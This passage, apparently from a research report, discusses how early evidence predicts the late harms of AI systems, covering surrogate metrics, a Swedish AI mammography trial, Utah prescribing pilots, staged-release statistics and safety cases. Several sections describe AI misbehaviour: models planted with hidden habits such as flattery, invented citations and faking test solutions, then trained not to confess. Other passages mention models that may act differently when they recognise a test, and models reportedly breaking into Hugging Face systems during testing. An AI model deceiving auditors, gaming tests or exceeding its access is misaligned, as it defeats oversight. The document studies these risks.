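In the exceptions, the early effect was the opposite of the later one. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. In both cases people clicked on the worse material when they saw it, then gradually lost interest in the site. ChatGPT's flattering update may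 have been a change of this kind, since users liked it in the A/B test.

Sigerson and colleagues also describe where surrogates fail. A surrogate that works for changes to notifications can mislead badly about changes to ranking, and even the simplest surrogates do poorly for new products and radical redesigns. A surrogate can also stop working once people target it. If users who are active after a week tend to be active after two months, a team might send everyone a notification on day seven. That would raise the early number without making anyone like the product more.

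Sigerson's experts conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, which is needed at least to find out which surrogates to trust. Their long-term outcome is also continued use, which for a companion app could be the harm itself. An app that made people dependent on it would score well on that measure after two weeks and even better after two years.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial in Sweden measured both the early and late effects of one AI design. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI program marked suspicious spots and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

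Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the early measures. The slow one was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published that count ten months later:

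| Measure | With AI | Without AI | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | AI cuts the reading by 44% | Whether women are better or worse off |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | AI finds more cancers | Whether finding them early helps |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | AI probably doesn't raise the rate by 20% or more | Whether AI lowers the rate |

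Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without it, and chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 13. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as this one had, to have a four in five chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

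*Sensitivity*, the share of all the cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. This increase alone doesn't prove that AI misses fewer cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With AI, the radiologists found 338 cancers instead of 262, which would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even if there had been 93 interval cancers in both groups.

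AI therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have troubled the woman, in which case finding them was *overdiagnosis* and she was treated for nothing. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems plausible, but harmless cancers also tend to be small. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a surrogate too. Doctors count them partly because researchers have linked them with higher mortality, as Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk factors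 for interval breast cancer*.

The trial used version 1.7 of the program, but clinics could get version 2.1 from December 2024, before the trial's interval cancer results were available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among the images of women who later had interval cancers, it gave that score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. The update mainly improved detection of cancers that radiologists already find. A hospital that judged it by those cancers would expect fewer interval cancers, but the interval cancer results give little reason to expect a drop.

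### Simulated years

Mammography researchers can get late outcomes from a cancer registry. AI safety researchers mostly have nothing like it, so two questions apply to each of their early measures. What evidence shows that the measure tracks the late outcome, and could anyone check this for a design unlike its predecessors?

Simulation works best when the delay itself can be run on a computer. If an agent starts to misbehave only after a thousand steps, testers can run it for a thousand steps. One small part of *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is an example. The researchers trained models to have hidden habits, one of which was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. An AI investigator then had to identify each model's habit. In one version of the experiment, it could read summaries of long simulated conversations that a tool called Petri had held with the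 model. The summaries plainly described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

Investigators found the right habit in 30.9% of runs with Petri's conversations and 35.5% without them. The conversations helped a lot with models that give in to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. With models that withhold information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37 of 64. Petri started from 106 prepared scenarios, largely about high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read the results asked the model far fewer questions of their own. A simulation covers the situations somebody thought of and can draw attention away from others.

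Some evidence suggests that simulated behaviour tracks real behaviour. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations mostly came close to the rates of misbehaviour in real use. Its tests based on a long-running agent's failures also tracked how safely the agent behaved in production. So developers can check this kind of measure within weeks of release, even for a fairly new design, if the misbehaviour is common enough to count and somebody is looking for it.

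Effects on people are harder to simulate. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a list of questions from a Singapore conference on AI, names a gradual increase in loneliness as one harm to measure and asks whether simulation can estimate risks to society. It offers no answer, and a little algebra suggests why the question is difficult. Imagine that each month with a companion app adds an amount e of loneliness, and that a fraction a of the previous month's extra loneliness persists. After n months the total is

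e × (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)

If a is 0.95, the total is 2.85e after three months and about 20e after ten years. If a is 0.99, it is 2.97e after three months and about 70e after ten years. Two simulated populations could both closely match a three-month trial and still differ more than threefold over ten years. Only a much longer study of real people could show which is right. A new design could also change a as well as e.

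### Models with planted flaws

When auditors search a model for hidden flaws and find none, the result means little unless someone knows how often such searches succeed. Nobody could measure that rate for HAWK's reviewers, but researchers can measure it for audits of AI models by planting flaws in a model and asking auditors who don't know what the flaws are to find them.

*AuditBench* is the largest such exercise so far. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and gave each copy one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each habit with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that habit. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the copies not to confess, which produced one model for each combination, 56 in all. The investigator, which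 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary questioning, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Some narrow habits were easy to find with the right tool. One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everybody else normally. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the habit in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

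Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points. If an evaluator starts with a 20% probability of a hidden flaw and audits catch 58% of flaws, a clean audit lowers that probability to 9.5%, ignoring false alarms. If audits catch only 22%, it falls to about 16%. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their models is most like a future one with a real flaw.

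Other planted-flaw experiments have the same difficulty. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted gender or race biases in a clinical setting. The auditor found the bias more often in models that expressed it more often (correlation 0.79). The success rate therefore depends heavily on how often the flaw that researchers happened to plant shows in the model's output. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a less demanding way to search. Further training a small part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it properly with other methods.

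In all these experiments, the researchers planted the flaws themselves. The results can show that auditors find planted flaws, but not that they find accidental ones, which may be spread more thinly through the model. A better check would be to record an audit's verdict before release and compare it, a year or two later, with the flaws that users found. Over many models, this would give a real detection rate, though only for past designs.

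### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal states, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. It might reveal a disposition before the model has had any occasion to act on it.

*AuditBench* contains a case that comes close. Some of its models were sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when someone mentioned particular laws. The investigator found this habit in 1 of 16 runs by ordinary questioning. It then got the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into features that people can label. The researchers had recorded those states while the model answered 50 general questions, and the features included some for AI governance and criticism of government. With this hint, the investigator asked about AI policy and found the habit in 8 of 16 runs. It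 found the habit in 14 runs with an *activation oracle*, a second model trained to describe the first one's internal states in words, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that only read the model's replies.

The tools could also mislead. One pushed the model's internal states towards honesty, and the model often confessed to faults it didn't have. The success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below the rate with no tool. In another case, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming tests. This was close to the right answer, since the model had been faking solutions to impossible problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the behaviour.

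A reading of this kind is useful if it predicts what the model will do later. Researchers can check predictions about habits they planted or behaviour they can stage. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust predictions about what a model would do with real power because researchers can't check them.

The evidence so far on how well the tools carry over to a different design is discouraging. For models that had learned their habits from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the tools that read or alter internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. Only the last stage of training differed between the two cases, while the underlying model and the 14 habits were the same. A new generation of models differs from the previous one much more than these models differed from each other.

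Interpretability also reveals little about the people who use a model. One of the 14 habits was a hidden preference for the user to become emotionally attached, and the investigator found it reliably just by chatting with the model. But whether a lonely 14-year-old would become attached, and still be attached at 20, depends on things that the model's internal states don't contain.

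## How can a system be released in steps as evidence grows?

An evaluator can make only a rough guess about late effects from early measures, but the company may still want to release the design. *Staged release* means widening a system's use in steps, with each step depending on the record of the one before. Few people use the system while its makers know little about it, and each safe period justifies letting somewhat more people use it.

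Strigini (2025) illustrates the reasoning with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. Someone who boards a brand-new model with no other information accepts a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. Now suppose the model makes 500 flights without an accident. A bad model would do this only 0.7% of the time, so the risk on the next flight falls to about one in 135,000. This drop comes entirely from the added evidence, since the plane hasn't changed. The early passengers take most of the risk, so there should be few of them.

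### From one car to nine

How large can each step be? Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work this out for self-driving vehicles and call the process *confidence bootstrapping*. They start with P, the probability that a design has no dangerous fault at all. If the fleet has driven for some time without an accident, the probability that it gets through a further period is

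[P + (1 − P) × A] / [P + (1 − P) × B]

B is the chance that a faulty design runs through the past period without failing, and A is the chance that it runs through both the past period and the next without failing. Nobody knows how bad a faulty design would be, so Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference and assume the worst case, a fault mild enough to have stayed hidden so far but serious enough to cause a failure soon.

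Suppose P, the probability that a design has no fault, is 80%, and the next period involves three times as much driving as the past one. In the most pessimistic case, a faulty design has about a 61% chance of getting through the past period with a clean record. Out of 100 designs, 80 have no fault and 20 are faulty. About 12 of the faulty ones get through the past period, and about 3 of those also get through the next. So about 92 designs have a clean record after the past period, and about 83 of them, or 90%, still have one after the next.

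Only the ratio between the two periods matters, so the rule is short:

T_hor = k × T_past

T_past is the amount of driving so far without an accident. T_hor, the *confidence horizon*, is how much more the fleet can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds the accepted limit. In this example the limit is 10%, and T_hor is three times T_past (k = 3). One test car that drives for a month without an accident justifies three cars for the next month. If those three cars also have no accident, the total is four accident-free car-months, which justify 12 more. Bishop and colleagues put nine cars on the road in the third month. If those have no accident either, the total of 13 car-months justifies another 39, enough for nine cars to drive for 4.3 months.

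Small steps require much less faith in the design than large ones. To be 95% confident that the next period will pass without an accident, an evaluator needs the following prior:

| Next period compared with the past | Prior that the design has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much driving | 95% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| One fifth | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth | 7% |

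For the largest step, almost all the confidence has to come from prior beliefs, as Littlewood and Strigini found for ordinary software. But someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault can still justify continuing if the next period adds only a fifth to the driving so far.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If k is 5, one clean year covers another five years for a fleet of constant size. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total distance grows with the square of time, so one clean year covers only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1). In another example, five vehicles run for two years and then ten more join every month. The horizon drops at once from ten years to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

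Releasing a design in steps limits how many vehicles are on the road when a fault first hurts somebody, but only if people notice that accident quickly and stop. The steps do not make the design itself safer, and if it has a fault and the fleet keeps driving, somebody will eventually be hurt.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an accident per trip stays the same, so neither the vehicle nor its use may change. For example, driving in summer is poor evidence of safety in winter. After one accident, the formula no longer gives any confidence, because it relies on the design having no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think the formula could cover the whole working life of a simple vehicle with a fixed job, such as a mining truck. For cars sold to millions of people, it suits only the early months, when a very low accident rate is practically as good as none.

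Chatbots change too often to satisfy these assumptions for long, though part of an old record can sometimes carry over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much carries over when self-driving vehicles move to a new setting. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting count as about 120 in the new one. This requires good reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous, and in the example difficult scenarios make up 9% of the new setting, compared with 14% of the old.

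Some safety engineers reject the approach. *SCSC Talk* (2022), on a blog about self-driving vehicle safety, argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. It would instead base each step on a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The formula at least makes each step's risk explicit, but a 10% chance of an accident is high if the accident could kill a pedestrian who never agreed to take part.

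### What the log leaves out

Each release step can only be as reliable as the record it depends on. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed.

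Knowing the kind of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter enormously after a single failure. In one example, an evaluator who knows which kind occurred needs about 1,000 times as many further failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence as one who doesn't. With weaker evidence beforehand, she can never regain it. That evidence may leave open the possibility that good monitors never miss a danger. If so, one miss could mean that this monitor is not a good one, however few failures it has in total. An evaluator whose log doesn't record the kind of failure can't draw that conclusion and ends up too optimistic.

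It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor failed at all. If the car brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked. A long clean run may also only mean that conditions stayed easy. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for good and bad results that come in streaks, the most cautious estimate of confidence rose at first as the clean run got longer, but eventually fell. A chatbot company that logs only "user complained" will also have trouble identifying failures, because it can't tell a boring reply from one that encouraged someone to stop taking their medication.

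### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a staged release of an AI that writes initial prescriptions. Adults can get topical acne treatments through an app from the company Nolla Health without visiting a doctor (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

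The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out how a company can release its prescribing AI in steps. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. Under the agreement, which lasts a year, the state relaxes certain rules for the company but expressly does not endorse its use of AI. A state can't waive federal law, and a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review first.

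If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. After 500 error-free cases, the bound falls to about 0.6%. Going from the first 100 patients to the next 400 means using the system on four times as many patients as it has been tested on. By Bishop's formula, we can be 95% confident of no errors among those 400 only if we were about 91% confident, before the first 100 cases, that the system has no fault that would cause one.

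An error-free record is unlikely if every disagreement with a clinician counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, there would be less than a 2% chance of seeing no disagreements in 100 cases. The bounds are therefore useful mainly for serious errors, and somebody should decide which errors count as serious before the pilot starts.

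The weekly sample is a much weaker check. Suppose a physician looks at 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. In 82% of weeks the sample will contain no wrong ones, and the physician will take five or six weeks on average to find the first, by which time the app could have issued thousands.

An earlier pilot in Utah shows how slowly evidence can accumulate. Since January 2026 an AI from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and that physicians are to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After about three months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation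 Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most outcome measures to later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the results from the first five months looked good but came from a small sample, which Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots, including one for psychiatric medication. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns that people agree to one use of AI in medicine and soon end up with far more of it than they planned. Even if each pilot grows carefully, its limits on patients don't restrict how many pilots the state approves.

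Some harms would never show up in these reviews. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned in a letter about Doctronic that patients could stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. Each renewal could still look reasonable to the physician who reviews it. For example, renewing an acne cream that half works might be acceptable each time, while the patient slowly develops scars.

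Other effects arise because the patient doesn't see a dermatologist in person. A dermatologist treating acne might notice a suspicious mole on a patient's neck, but the app asks only for pictures of the face, and the reviewing physician sees only what the app collected. Nolla hopes for the opposite effect, that the app will free dermatologists to see more people at risk of skin cancer. Checking prescriptions can't show which effect is larger. If the approved list includes antibiotic gels, easier access could also breed resistant bacteria, which would harm people who never used the app. Reviewing 10,000 prescriptions instead of 500 would give a tighter bound on prescribing errors but wouldn't measure any of these effects.

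### Following people after release

To find such effects, researchers need to follow people who have the system and compare them with people who don't. A staged release makes this easier, because some people have to wait anyway. If Utah chose at random which applicants got the acne app first, it could later compare their skin and medical records with those of the people who waited. The comparison ends once everyone has access, so researchers studying slow effects need some people to wait longer.

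A large company can do this with millions of users. If OpenAI withheld a new companion feature from a random 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, the comparison group would have 12 million people, enough to detect even the 0.5% relative rise in depression that no realistic trial could find. Someone would still have to measure depression in millions of people, and many people without the feature would use a similar one from a rival. Comparing users also can't show effects on a whole society, because both groups live in it.

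Medicine has long experience of monitoring products after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a special announcement. The median time from approval to the first such problem was 4.2 years. Only three products were withdrawn, so most of the problems didn't outweigh the benefits. The result is still useful for choosing a prior on how often serious problems appear after release, because the researchers started from a complete list of products rather than from famous disasters.

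Surveillance after release works best when the harm is unusual and appears quickly. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of a rare bowel blockage in vaccinated babies, often within two weeks of a dose, and health officials suspended its use. Later studies put the risk at around one in 10,000, which was too low for the trials before approval to establish.

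Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it five years later because it caused heart attacks. Heart attacks, like breast cancer, are too common for extra cases to stand out to a doctor. An early trial had found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart. The matter was settled by a trial against placebo, which Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Loneliness and poor writing are also common, so as harms they resemble the heart attacks more than the bowel blockage.

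Voluntary reports also miss most cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If each harmed patient has only a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 54% chance that none of ten harmed patients will be. A lack of reported serious incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone is actively looking for them.

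Aviation does better because airlines and crews must report serious incidents as well as accidents. Investigators analyse the reports, so the industry can learn from a near miss before anyone dies. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen for decades under such schemes, though aircraft and training have improved too. With chatbots, it is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. A developer can recognise an attempt to send a file to the wrong person, but nobody files a report when a teenager cancels an evening with friends.

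### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people usually discover a technology's harms too late to do much about them. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*.

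CFCs show how a product can become hard to replace before its harm is known. Changing the gas in 1930 would have inconvenienced a few manufacturers, but nobody knew a reason to, and by 1987 governments had to replace it in refrigerators and factories around the world. Leaded petrol is a weaker example, because Henderson gave a good reason for caution while sales were still suspended. Governments did eventually phase out both products, so late control can be costly but still possible.

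Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they could manage without knowing all the effects in advance, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. Mistakes should be easy to discover and correct, and should do little harm even before anyone corrects them. Operators should be able to adjust the technology while it runs, and it should leave other options open. Staged release follows the same approach by keeping a technology small and easy to change for longer while people learn about it.

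For a companion app, this advice could mean that the company can switch off long-term memory for teenagers without withdrawing the whole product. Schools that adopt an AI tutor could keep enough teachers to manage without it. Both measures cost money and look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

The simplest way to correct a mistake in software is *rollback*, which means restoring an earlier version. OpenAI took about a day to roll back a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. But a system is harder to withdraw once people depend on it, and for a companion app that dependence may be the harm itself. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it soon brought the model back for paying customers. Some of those users had grown attached to it. Rollback is impossible for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the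 developer can't recall the copies.

Using a variety of systems helps to keep options open when one fails. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Computers with other operating systems kept working. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages.

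Suppose each AI design has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same design, there is a 10% chance that a flaw affects everyone. If users are divided evenly among ten designs whose flaws are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one design is flawed. In that case, the flaws will probably affect only 10% or 20% of users, and comparing the designs will help reveal them. Using a variety of designs therefore makes some problem more likely but a widespread one less likely. The benefit shrinks if the designs share flaws, as models trained on much the same text may well do.

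### When steps don't help

A staged release protects people only if each step lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a company starts with 100 users and triples the number at each step, passing a billion after 15 steps. If the harm takes five years to appear and the company waits that long at each step, the release takes 75 years. If each step lasts three months, the company passes a billion users in under four years, before any harm has appeared in the first 100.

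Some harms appear only at a certain scale, such as a market crash when many copies of an AI adviser recommend selling at once. If 1% of investors used the adviser, its advice would hardly move prices, so the early steps of a release would look safe. They would also look safe for a model that misuses power only once it has enough of it.

Sudden harms can affect everyone at once after years of safe use. If attackers discover in the third year how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, every copy becomes vulnerable on the same day. Keeping a step small also doesn't limit irreversible harm that spreads by itself. If an AI helps one person make a contagious virus, it makes little difference whether that person was one of 100 users or one of a billion.

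Harm can also occur before the first release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators therefore argue that outsiders should test models during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," wrote Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who expects a capable misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests.

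That argument is convincing for hacking and sabotage, which a capable model with access to computers could carry out without any public users. It is much weaker for loneliness or lost skills, because those harms grow with the number of people who use the system. A developer therefore needs to release a system in steps inside the company as well as outside it. A new version could start with a few closely watched copies and no internet connection, and get more tools only after a clean record. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter restrictions and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

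Internal steps also need time, and some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. With the same prior and accepted risk as Bishop's test cars, three days without a failure would justify nine more days at the same scale, which is far less exposure than a launch to hundreds of millions of people.

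## How is inconclusive evidence combined into a case for release?

Before releasing a companion app, a company might have a three-month trial, an audit for hidden flaws, a batch of replayed conversations and a clean record from its first thousand users. None of these shows how the app will affect people over five years, and the company can't simply add them up. It needs a safety case, which is a written argument from the evidence to a decision. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes the argument and the regulator checks it for flaws.

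*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. *Evidence* is anything that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the two, which people tend to leave out. "We tested it for six weeks, so it's safe" has a claim and evidence but gives no reason to think six weeks would reveal the harm. A good case also records the reasons for doubting each step, which engineers call *defeaters*, and what anyone has done about them.

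### A small case for a companion app

Suppose the company claims that, out of every 100 adults who use its app for five years, the app will leave at most two extra people without a close friend. It argues that this follows from three supporting claims. The evidence and the evaluator's confidence in each are invented:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
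| The app hardly changes loneliness or evenings with friends in the first three months | A randomised trial | Later users may be lonelier than the volunteers | 90% |
| These early measures predict who will be friendless after five years | Old records that follow people for five years | Nobody in the records had a companion app | 70% |
| Later versions will affect people much as the tested version did | The company tests every update | Those tests last days, not months | 85% |

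If the three doubts are independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 54%. If the evaluator can't assume independence, she can rely on only 45%, which is 100 minus the three doubts of 10, 30 and 15. The app might be harmless even if one of the claims is false, so the probability that it is safe may be higher than she can establish from this argument.

The second claim is the weakest. A trial with ten times as many people could at best remove the doubt about the first claim, which would raise the total to 60%. Raising her confidence in the second claim to 90% would bring the total to 69%. The company should therefore spend its next million on following people who already use such apps, although the results would take years. Without the table, it would probably have paid for the larger trial.

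### What a 1% doubt does to a tiny number

Engineers often state a numerical claim and how sure they are of it, for example "I'm 99% sure that this fails at most once in a million uses." *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what failure probability an engineer with that belief can safely report to someone else.

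Call the claimed failure probability y and the doubt about it x. With probability 1 − x, the system fails at most a fraction y of the time. The engineer has said nothing about the remaining x, so in the worst case the system then fails every time. The probability that the next use fails is therefore at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With y at one in a million and x at 1%, this comes to 0.010001, or about one in a hundred, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. If she had claimed one in a billion with the same 1% doubt, the result would still be about one in a hundred. To support even one in 1,000, she would have to be 99.91% sure of one in 10,000.

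The worst case is rather unrealistic, since the first use would reveal a system that fails every time. So Bishop and colleagues also worked out what an engineer can claim after seeing some uses without a failure. If she is 99% sure that the failure probability is below one in 2,000, she can claim only about one in 95 before testing, but about one in 1,750 after 50 uses without a failure. By the same formula, an engineer who is 99% sure that it is below one in a million could go from claiming one in a hundred to about one in 210,000 after 1,000 uses without a failure, which is far better than her belief or the tests could support alone.

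This isn't possible for slow harms. If a "use" means five years with a companion app, the company has no completed uses before release, so the doubt determines the limit.

Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the tests are realistic and that no failures are missed. According to Bishop and colleagues' figures, 4,602 uses without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, if both assumptions hold. If an engineer is only 90% sure that they hold, the tests guarantee her about 89% confidence, and more tests cannot raise that guarantee above 90%.

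When the evidence falls short, a company can also claim less. When the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England went through licensing in the early 1990s, its designers needed the software system for emergency shutdown to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it. The companion app's makers could likewise drop the five-year claim and ask to release the app for one year, to adults, with a daily limit.

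### Two arguments with the same weak spot

Adding a second, independent argument can also reduce doubt. Suppose a month of attacks by outside experts has a 10% chance of failing to reveal that a design is harmful, and a set of automated tests has the same chance. If their errors are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

But both methods may assume that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and that both methods miss the harm if it is. If the rest of their errors are independent, both will miss the harm about 5.3% of the time, five times the rate given by the simple multiplication. Ten more sets of tests that rely on the same assumption would not bring the figure below 5%.

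Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied such two-part arguments in 2007. In one plausible example, adding a formal proof to a programme of testing cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, an entirely favourable second argument left them less confident than before. This can happen when a result is so good that it casts doubt on the test. An evaluator who sees a model tell the truth in all 10,000 honesty tests may wonder whether the model knows it is being tested.

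It therefore helps to choose pieces of evidence that would be wrong for different reasons. A trial that counts how many evenings people spend with friends has many weaknesses, but a model's ability to recognise laboratory tests would not undermine it, because the participants are really using the model.

### Adapting safety cases to AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that testing can't establish very low failure rates for critical systems such as flight controls, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. They think nobody can currently have that understanding of a system that learned its behaviour from examples. They would put as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler components that check what it does. In the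 Utah acne pilot, for example, an ordinary program could reject any prescription that isn't on the approved list. The safety case would then include a strong claim about that program and only a weak one about the AI.

This advice is good where a checker can recognise a bad output. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a checker often can't do this without using AI itself, as when a self-driving car has to see other vehicles. The problem is worse for slow harms, since no program can tell from one friendly reply that a friendship will lapse in three years. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that serious accidents often happen because engineers defined the system too narrowly, leaving out the people around it. Their fallback is *resilience*, the ability to recover from failures and learn from them. They recommend it for new technologies where some failures are tolerable, but not where the harm would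 be irreversible.

A January 2026 proposal by Lee and colleagues deals more directly with hazards that appear late. A traditional safety case stays much the same until the design changes, but AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and sometimes only after people have started using it. A firm that builds on another company's model may also find that the model has changed without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want a safety case that its owners keep revising, with claims tied to live measurements of the system. They provide reusable templates and try them out on a government system that evaluates tenders.

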